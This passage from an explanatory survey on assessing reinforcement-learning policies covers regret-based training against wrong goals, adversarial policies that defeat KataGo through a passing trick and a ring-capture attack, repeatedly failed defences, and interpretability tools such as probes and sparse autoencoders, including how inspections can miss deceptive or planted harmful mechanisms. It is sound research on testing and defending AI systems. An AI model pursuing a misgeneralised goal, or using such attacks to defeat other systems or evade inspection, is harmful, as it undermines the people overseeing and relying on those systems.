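The alternative is to train on *regret*, the gap between a policy's expected return and the best possible one. For a policy π and a mix of levels Λ, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where V is the expected return. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it. A second program, the adversary, selects the levels. If a simulated mouse always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, the adversary can raise its regret by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse then has to train on those.

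The team proves that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return after deployment, however the mix of levels changes. If the policy can observe the whole level, a single policy could be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the worst.

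This guarantee is strong, but it holds only for levels that the adversary can choose, and only if the reward is correct in those levels. It also assumes that training gets within ε of the optimum, which current methods do not always achieve.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner of the maze, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of the task with keys and chests. They set the share of distinguishing levels at zero and at values from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless the share reached about 10 per cent in the corner and chest worlds, or about 1 per cent in the dish world, so the 2 per cent that was enough for CoinRun is not a general rule.

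The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner world, all of them worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The best combination worked in all three worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 were. Its adversary could edit levels as well as select them, and it used a separate program, which few real tasks have, to calculate the exact best return for each level.

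Without it, the adversary has to estimate regret by comparing the policy's current return with its highest past return on that level. Suppose a maze has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one each time, the estimated regret is zero, and the adversary moves on from the level even though the agent still has a lot to learn there. In the world with keys and chests, the level-editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

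The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to find. If the original mix had none, the adversary could not select any, and in the main experiments its edits could not create them. When the team allowed edits that could create them, training succeeded even when the original mix had none.

Testers can check whether a policy has learned the wrong goal by varying the features that stayed fixed in training. Shah and colleagues warn that there are always many such features and that nobody can anticipate all the ones that matter. Occasionally, testers can see the problem in the policy itself, as in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), where the policy is a readable decision tree that makes it evident that the agent has not learned the general goal.

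### Whether a network has goals at all

Some researchers object that we read too much into a network when we say it has "goals". In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is goal-directed, either from its behaviour or from its internal workings. They criticise a definition under which a mouse has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its movements. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every path to the black hole is optimal, so aimless wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit.

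Their more practical objection is that it is hard to tell how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its movements fit all three. Examining its brain would not settle the question, because someone would still have to decide which of these goals a pattern of activity represents. The CoinRun agent raises the same difficulty. Langosco and colleagues ruled out "go to the wall", but they accept that other objectives might also explain what the agent did.

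The usual reply is that the word "goal" need not refer to anything inside the network. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the policy performs the corresponding task well, without requiring an internal representation or desire. Several goals can fit the same behaviour. Brown and Young require even less, defining a preference as the proportion of episodes in which an agent reaches one object before another. The statement "It reached the blue diamond first in 80 of 100 mazes" can be checked whether or not the network wants anything. The consistency of the choices was also a real finding, since the scores could have failed to predict the held-out pairs.

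Langosco and colleagues tried to measure goal-seeking by calculating the probability that a path through a grid came from an agent seeking some square rather than from a simple rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. A path to the goal's old location scored 0.9999, and a mostly random path scored 0.07. But they constructed these paths themselves instead of taking them from trained networks, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

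Measuring a policy's choices answers the objection only for the situations tested. Even there, a failure to reach an object may reflect a lack of ability rather than interest, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes. Predicting what a policy will do in new situations still requires choosing a description, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that past behaviour never singles out one. Testers can compare descriptions by finding a situation where the descriptions imply different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall.

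## Failures that appear only against an opponent

Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed a wrong goal, but no opponent chose the coin's position. In games, markets and traffic, a policy's situation depends partly on other agents, and one of them may be looking for actions that make the policy fail. Such an agent can cause a failure in nearly every episode, even if that failure almost never happens in ordinary use.

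*Average-case* performance is how well a policy does against the opponents and situations it normally meets, and *worst-case* performance is how well it does against the most damaging ones. If f(π, o) is the probability that policy π fails against opponent o, the two failure rates are

$$F_{\text{average}}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\big[f(\pi,o)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad F_{\text{worst}}=\max_{o\in O}f(\pi,o)$$

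where D is the ordinary mix of opponents and O is the set of all opponents that the policy could face. Suppose a game program has a single blind spot, which an opponent reaches by making ten particular moves in a row, and ordinary players make each of those moves 1 time in 20. They will stumble on the blind spot about once in 10 trillion games, while a player who knows the ten moves can win every time.

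Random testing and importance sampling estimate the average failure rate, because they weight each failure by how often it would occur in use. To study the worst case, researchers train an *adversarial policy*, an agent whose only purpose is to make one particular agent fail. The most thorough experiments of this kind concern the Go program KataGo.

### How KataGo learned to play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. KataGo learned by *self-play*, in which a program plays against itself and trains on the results. Its network estimates which moves are promising and how likely the player is to win from the current position. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible sequences of moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its move choices better match the search results and its estimates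 of winning better match how the games ended. The improved network guides the next round of searches. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

KataGo is extremely strong. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. He said he chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

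Self-play gives the network practice in defending any weakness that one side finds, and idealised versions of it converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A policy trained this way can still be exploited, because both sides are the same network, and if neither tries a certain plan, neither learns how to answer it.

### Winning at Go by playing it badly

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a network from random weights to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their program learned only from its own moves, so that it would not simply imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, which required running that network but not seeing its weights. As its win rate rose, it progressed from playing an early, weak checkpoint of KataGo to playing stronger ones, and then versions that used more search.

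The first opponent exploited the rule that two passes in a row end the game. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version.

A second opponent, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The opponent leaves a small, weak group on the board, and KataGo surrounds it with a large ring of connected stones. The opponent meanwhile surrounds the ring from the outside, fills the last empty points beside it, and captures the whole ring. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but its estimated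 chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

This opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judge KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the opponent still won 72 per cent. This rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58 to 84 per cent.

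The opponent is a poor player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A rating based on ordinary games is reliable only if such circles are rare among strong players.

Game theorists measure this kind of weakness with a policy's *exploitability*, the gap between what the best possible opponent achieves against it and what that opponent would achieve against perfect play. If players alternate colours, perfect play limits any opponent to half the wins, so a 97.3 per cent win rate implies an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. Nobody can calculate the exact value for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. Training an opponent gives only a lower bound, because a stronger opponent may exist.

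A Go expert on the team studied the recorded games and learned to set up the ring without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and could win even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have used the method against KataGo and four other Go programs. The trained opponent did much worse against programs it had not practised on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. It still chose its moves as if its opponents would play like KataGo, whereas the expert understood the plan and could adapt it.

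### Three attempts at a repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each:

- *Known positions.* From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The share was 0.08 per cent at first and later grew to a few tenths of a per cent.
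- *Nine rounds of attack and defence.* Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest opponent, trained the opponent against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each defensive round, 18 per cent of KataGo's games were against the opponent and the rest were self-play.
- *A different architecture.* KataGo's network processed the board through layers that look for local patterns. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

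The table shows how often the opponents won. The last column gives the compute used to train the opponent, including any earlier versions it was built from, as a share of the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Defence | Opponent | Defender's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None | Original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
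| Known positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last opponent in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
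| Nine rounds | Last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Opponent from outside the series | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Opponent from outside the series | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

For the original attack, Wang and colleagues put the share at 14 per cent, because they estimated KataGo's own training cost to be lower.

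Training on known positions worked well against the original opponent, but new opponents found other versions of the ring attack. One found a different attack, the "gift," in which KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones and then cannot take a stone back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The network made this mistake even though it had trained under the rule and its input marked the forbidden moves.

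The nine rounds produced a network that beat all the earlier opponents in the series, but the last opponent still won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. The defence also weakened the network's ordinary play somewhat. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo won 66 per cent of its games against the defended one, so a developer who tested the two only against each other would have released the one that was easier to exploit.

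The figure of 467 per cent for the vision transformer is high mainly because the program under attack had trained for only 563 processor-days. Most of the opponent's computing had gone into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting it took about 410 more processor-days. The result counts against the idea that layers that detect local patterns cause the flaw. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, although they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

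### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

A mixed architecture has done better on known cases. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated local pattern layers with transformer layers and trained the network on games between strong human players. Using 24 games from the original ring attack, they estimated that the attack would succeed 23.91 per cent of the time, compared with 70.44 per cent for a network with only local layers. However, KataGo's defended versions had also done well against the original attack before new opponents beat them.

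In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cited these attacks as examples of imperfections in programs trained by self-play. KataGo moved to transformers in summer 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, describes fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of the transformer networks against a newly trained opponent, so it is unknown whether the ring attack still works against them. Shin's victory does not answer this, because he won the deciding game by quietly securing territory.

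### What playing strength and inspection missed

Wang and colleagues found both weaknesses by training an opponent to win by any legal means. They knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before, although anyone could download KataGo's networks and inspect the weights, and professionals and amateurs had played against the program and used it to analyze games since 2019.

The researchers found traces of the problem inside the network by comparing its activations on a ring position with those on the same position with the ring broken by a single stone. The activations were fairly similar through layer 25 but differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Training on known positions changed the same parts. This comparison could help explain the flaw, but it required already knowing which positions to compare.

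A commenter on the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or it might have so many separate errors that someone can always train a new opponent to exploit another. The results of Tseng and colleagues fit the second possibility better. The successive rings look much alike to a person, and the answer is always to capture the stones inside. The defended networks had trained on many rings but still failed when the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it changed.

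Adding one rule stopped the passing trick. To counter the rings, however, KataGo's developers can only add examples to its training and then see whether another opponent succeeds.

Failed attacks can also be misleading. Three of the opponents in the nine-round series did fairly badly against the networks they had trained to beat, which made those networks look robust. The final opponent later beat all three networks. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck in training and that the three networks were no safer than the rest.

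They also propose a standard that does not require perfect play, calling a system *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably get a much better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard. KataGo can play far better than any person in hard positions and still play worse than an amateur in easy ones.

### The cost of an attack and the need for an opponent

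The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent from outside the nine-round series won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096, where its progress stalled. The gift attack also weakened as KataGo searched more. Five per cent of the defender's computing is still 1,401 days on one data-centre graphics processor, or two weeks on a hundred of them, which a company could afford more easily than a hobbyist.

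Over the nine rounds, training opponents to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. But attackers can also share what they find. The expert who beat KataGo by hand needed only game records and practice, and human experts have also reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs.

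Similar weaknesses appear in other games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a policy that earned 240 points when paired with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversarial partner. The agents could not see each other's position, and the policy relied on both of them moving clockwise around each other. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary took away some of the legal moves of agents trained by self-play. In simplified poker games, the adversary's chosen removals did 2.2 times as much harm as random removals in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Few real opponents can take away another agent's legal moves, so this experiment is weaker evidence about deployment than the Go games, in which the attacker only placed stones or passed.

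Many policies face no opponent. No one is trying to make the InnoCube satellite tumble, and a factory arm that moves parts behind a locked fence is in much the same position. For these policies, the failure rate under realistic conditions matters more than the worst behaviour a trained attacker could provoke. It would be a mistake to reject a satellite controller because a hypothetical opponent might defeat it.

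Wang and colleagues mention automated trading and self-driving cars as systems in which similar failures could be serious. A trading policy has opponents from the start, because traders profit from one another's errors. A self-driving car may acquire opponents later, if people discover that it always stops when someone steps towards the kerb. Some of them will then do it for fun, and the car will get stuck more often than it did in earlier test drives.

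## Reading a policy's internal workings

Wang and colleagues found a trace of KataGo's weakness inside its network, but only after games against a trained opponent had given them positions to compare. Other researchers try to learn how a policy works before anyone knows where it fails. They usually need white-box access because most of their methods record a network's activations as it runs, and some change them.

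Some methods support much stronger claims than others. The weakest methods identify which parts of the input affect an action. With the strongest, a researcher predicts how changing one quantity inside the network will change the behaviour, then makes the change to test the prediction.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a copy of the policy's input with the most influential parts highlighted. Saulières gives as an example the maps that Greydanus and colleagues made for Atari agents. Their program blurs one small patch of the screen, runs the network again and measures how much its outputs change:

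$$S_{ij}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a\big(z_a-z_a^{(ij)}\big)^2$$

Here z_a is the network's output for action a on the original screen, and z_a^(ij) is its output when the patch at position (i, j) is blurred. If blurring the ball changes the output for "left" from 2.0 to 1.2 and the output for "right" from 1.0 to 1.6, the patch scores 0.5. The program repeats this across the screen and colours each patch by its score. Other versions calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output.

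Such a map supports the claim that the network's outputs for this screen depend on this patch, but people tend to read more into it. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and a ball that gets through a gap can clear many bricks from behind. A map that highlights the gap does not by itself show that the agent is aiming for it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers had published many such stories but seldom tested them. Atrey and colleagues tested several by changing the game. If a Breakout agent looks for gaps in the wall, the highlighting should follow a gap when it moves along the wall, but it often did not. In the maze game Amidar, they altered the displayed score in several ways. The changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees but produced similar maps, so the maps were a poor guide to how much the agent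 depended on the display.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same output. Some methods are insensitive to the network's weights, a serious defect in a method meant to explain what the network has learned.

An assessor can still use a saliency map to decide what to test. If the map highlights the score display, the assessor can hide the display and see whether the agent plays worse. But for the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, a map highlighting the coin would have been falsely reassuring, because the network could have used the coin only as a sign that the end wall was near.

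### Attribution and editing

*Attribution* methods divide an output among the quantities that produced it, which can be activations inside the network as well as pixels. One widely used formula, integrated gradients, gives activation h_i the share

$$A_i=h_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial V(\alpha h)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha$$

of an output V, such as the network's estimate of future reward. The formula scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of h_i along the way. The shares sum to the difference between V(h) and V(0), so nothing is left over. Going all the way from zero matters when an effect levels off. Suppose V equals h until h reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At h = 3, a small change in h has no effect, and a method that considers only small changes would call h irrelevant. Integrated gradients credits it with the full 1 point.

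In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained on the video game CoinRun. They combined the activations of one layer into a small number of features and looked at which parts of the game activated each. Some features responded to recognisable things, such as buzzsaws or enemies moving left. They then used attribution to show how each feature raised or lowered the network's estimate of future reward.

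These labels could have been as fanciful as the Breakout story, so the team tested them. If a feature is how the network detects buzzsaws, an agent without it should run into buzzsaws but otherwise play much as before. The team edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the feature, and the agent then failed far more often at buzzsaws. Removing the feature for enemies moving left also made the agent fail more often against those enemies.

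This is much better evidence than a saliency map, because the team made the prediction first and it could have been wrong. It is also modest evidence against premise 1 of the argument about testing, that nobody can tell what a policy will do by inspecting it. However, the team predicted the failures of a network they had deliberately damaged, and a developer would gain more from a prediction of how the intact network will fail.

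How well the method works also depends on how the network was trained. Hilton and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer levels had features that were harder to interpret, and they suggested that a network develops recognisable features only when its training is varied enough. If they are right, policies with the narrowest training will be the hardest to inspect, even though they need it most.

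An explanation of how an agent estimates reward may also not explain how it chooses actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the parts of a CoinRun agent that handled these two tasks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

Comparing estimated and actual reward can still help sort failures. In *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance*, Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues (2023) used software to group similar moments from the episodes of a public policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. In one group of final moments, both the estimate and the reward were low, and the images showed hard crashes. In another, the estimate was high but the reward was low, because the craft had drifted off the screen. The second group deserves more attention, since an operator relying on the policy's own estimate would have had no warning. KataGo's losses to the ring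 attack would also belong in this group, although an assessor would have needed games containing the attack to see them.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a constant, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers keep probes simple so that a probe cannot compute the answer itself from raw information.

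A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain certain information, but the network may not use it. The activations of a network that steers a car may record how bright the sky is because the sky is in the camera image, even if the brightness does not affect the steering. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the policy acts differently.

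Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and solving a level usually takes planning. Unlike KataGo, the agent has no separate search program, only a network that keeps a memory from step to step. Nobody gave it a planning algorithm or trained it to predict what its moves would do.

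The team trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes predicted both from the agent's activations well before the moves took place, and did much better than similar probes that received only the picture of the board. Together, the predictions form a route that anyone can draw on the level.

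Bush and colleagues also used the probes to change the agent's plan. A linear probe has a direction in activation space that corresponds to, for example, "the agent will enter this square from the left". They added such directions to the activations at selected squares to encode a different route from the one the agent would have taken. The agent usually followed the new route, even when it was longer.

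They also watched the network form plans. It extended routes from the boxes and the target squares at the same time, and changed any that turned out to be blocked. Extra computing steps before the first move made the plans more accurate and let the agent solve some levels that it otherwise failed.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how the network does this by tracing the calculation through the weights of a similar Sokoban network. For each direction, a set of activations marks the squares where a box will move that way. Weights connecting these sets shift a mark to the next square, so a route lengthens step by step, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps, which leaves room for another route.

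An assessor with these tools could read the agent's intended route before it moves and check it for undesirable moves, such as pushing a box into a corner. This is an exception to premise 1, but Sokoban is an unusually favourable case because the board is a small grid, the network's layers keep the same grid, and the researchers could guess which facts a plan would need to contain. A failed probe would have been hard to interpret, since the network might have had no plans or might have stored them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

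### Sparse autoencoders on robot policies

To use a probe, researchers have to choose a fact in advance. With a *sparse autoencoder*, they can look for recurring patterns in the activations without specifying any facts. The autoencoder is needed because single activations rarely have a clear meaning. A network represents more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation helps represent several.

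The autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions u_i, chosen from a large stock:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i\alpha_i u_i\qquad\text{with loss}\qquad \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i$$

Here b is a constant and α_i ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises using many features at once, and a larger λ makes the approximation sparser.

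Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a method called MIND on this idea. They applied it to *vision-language-action models*, which take a camera image and an instruction in words and output robot arm movements. These models learn mainly by imitation. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further to copy expert robot movements. The MIND results therefore concern policies that are as opaque as DRL policies but are mostly trained differently.

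For OpenVLA, a policy with seven billion weights, Ahmed and colleagues split the 4,096 activations at each position in one layer into 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Naming the features is where such studies easily go wrong, because a person who looks at a feature's strongest examples can usually think of something they have in common. MIND uses a fixed rule instead:

1. Before looking at any feature, the researchers list possible names, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next".
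2. A feature can take a name if the named fact is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature fires, and if the feature fires at least 5 per cent of the times the fact is true. It must also have fired at least 50 times.
3. The name counts only if the feature passes again on new episodes. There it must fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of the firings from any one of them.

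On OpenVLA, features passed the naming rule even on a task not used in any part of the method. When the team applied the same rule to single activations, random directions and an untrained copy of the network, none qualified for a name.

However, the 5 per cent threshold is low. Suppose the gripper is about to close in 2,000 frames, and a feature fires in 190 of those and 10 others. The feature passes because 95 per cent of its firings are correct and it covers 9.5 per cent of the relevant frames, yet it misses the other 1,810. Several features may share a name and fill some of these gaps. Still, although a feature's firing is good evidence that the fact is true, its failure to fire is only weak evidence that the fact is false. This affects MIND's explanations, which report a concept as something the policy "did not represent" if its feature never fired.

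Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a feature influences the policy's actions by *clamping* it, which means holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while a simulated robot worked. For 12 of 14 motion concepts on OpenVLA, clamping raised the share of steps in which the arm moved as the concept describes from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Clamping other features or random directions never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points.

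On a second policy, π0.5, clamping a feature named for movement in one direction made the arm move the opposite way. The share of steps in the named direction fell from 36 to 6 per cent. The name was accurate, because the feature fired when the arm was about to move in that direction. Ahmed and colleagues traced the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, and ordinary probes also gave the wrong direction. An engineer who suppressed the feature to stop a movement might therefore get more of it. Clamping also pushes a feature beyond its normal range, so it proves that the feature can move the arm, but not that it does so in ordinary operation.

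Häon and colleagues had earlier changed the speed of OpenVLA in simulation without an autoencoder. They found groups of neurons linked to words such as "fast" and "slow" and fixed their activations at high values. The arm moved about 28 per cent further on average with the "fast" groups activated than with the "slow" ones, although OpenVLA's training on robot movements had included no explanation of what either word meant for an action.

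### Detecting a failure from named features

MIND also uses its named features to detect when a robot is failing. It computes a score as a weighted sum of the features' recent activity and raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. Because the score is a weighted sum, MIND can calculate how much each concept contributed. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or mistimed the grasp. A high contribution from "gripper closing next", with no activity from "gripper near bowl", would suggest that it mistimed the grasp.

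The table compares this alarm with one that uses all the raw activations. The main figure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The percentage is the share of successful episodes with a false alarm.

| Policy and task | Named features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
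| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, pot and lid | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

The scores of 0.991 and 0.988 are effectively a tie. The named features did better in practice on those tasks, catching 99 per cent of failures rather than 95 and raising the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began rather than 25. The main achievement is showing that an alarm made only of named quantities can work about as well as one nobody can interpret.

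On the physical robot, neither alarm in the table was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which were short because an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds. A combined version of the named-feature alarm did better, catching 8 of 11 failures on the pot-and-lid task with one false alarm. On the cup task, it caught every failure with the second cup but none with the first, because the attempts with the first cup ended before reaching any state the alarm had learned from.

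The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. A language model turned each record of features into a short written diagnosis, which identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On the physical robot, it was right in 3 of the 8 cases that could be scored. Features for holding the lid sometimes activated briefly when the robot had never grasped it, and the diagnosis then identified the wrong step as the failure. An assessor could reasonably use the alarm as a safeguard during operation, after checking it on the same machine, but should treat the diagnosis as a suggestion about where to look.

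### Recovering a model of the environment from choices alone

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent must contain a *world model*, whatever its network looks like. A world model here means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They show how to calculate this model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the network.

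The agent must accept goals as part of its input. For every goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, it must succeed at least 80 per cent as often as a perfect agent.

The method offers the agent a series of either-or choices. Suppose an assessor wants to know how often a robot drops a wet bottle. The assessor asks it to make 100 lifts and either drop at most k bottles or drop more than k, with a different first action for each goal. A capable agent starts on the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it chooses "more than k" for values of k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 upwards, it drops about 30 per cent of the bottles.

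If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate calculated from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Agents that manage longer goals must contain more accurate models. With n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the estimate for an outcome with a probability of 30 per cent is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. But for an outcome with a probability of 0.1 per cent, the permitted error is 0.5 percentage points, five times the probability. The estimate could be zero, so the guarantee is weakest for the rare events that matter most in a safety assessment.

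The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption excludes permanent damage, since no sequence of actions leads back from a wrecked car to an intact one. The theorem does not cover most of the policies in the earlier experiments anyway, because they do not accept a wide range of goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the environment can be recovered in this way from agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action.

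They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's competence assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Such a model could show an assessor what a capable agent has learned about its surroundings, including effects the assessor did not know about, but not how the agent will use that knowledge. An agent that knows which push will topple a shelf could use this knowledge to avoid the push or to make it. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes this information, and they leave open whether the agent plans with it.

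### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Bush and colleagues needed one convincing demonstration to establish that their agent forms plans. A safety assessor often has to establish instead that a policy contains no mechanism that would cause harm, and an assessor who finds none may have missed one.

In the MIND study, an autoencoder missed concepts that linear probes found in the same policy. On the physical robot, the probes could read every concept on the list from both main parts of π0.5. In the part that generates the movements, the autoencoder yielded named features for only five concepts on one task and eight on the other at the final stage of the calculation, and for none at the first stage. If one of the missing concepts had been "about to hit a person", a report based on those features would not have mentioned it.

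The autoencoder is also only an approximation. On one set of OpenVLA tasks, it left 22 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained at new starting positions, and a rare, harmful pattern could lie in that remainder. Barez and colleagues describe a further problem they call proxy fidelity. A simplified copy may reproduce a network's activations by a different calculation, so the original may contain a mechanism that the copy lacks.

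They advise researchers to state how much they examined. Others can check the claim "We found no deceptive mechanism among the tenth of components with the highest attribution scores", but "there is no deceptive mechanism" goes far beyond the evidence. Even careful positive findings can change. Researchers have published one explanation of how small networks learn a certain kind of algebra, then a rival one, and then a third that showed both to be incomplete.

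Inspectors can make a clean result more informative by measuring how often their method finds faults that someone has planted. Suppose that 10 per cent of policies of some type contain a harmful mechanism, and that inspectors find it in 75 per cent of the networks where it was planted, with no false alarms. A clean inspection then lowers the probability of a harmful mechanism from 10 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. This is useful evidence but far from proof, and it holds only if planted faults are about as easy to find as those that arise in training. Barez and colleagues want shared tests with known mechanisms for a similar purpose, and they call the lack of good evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing problem.

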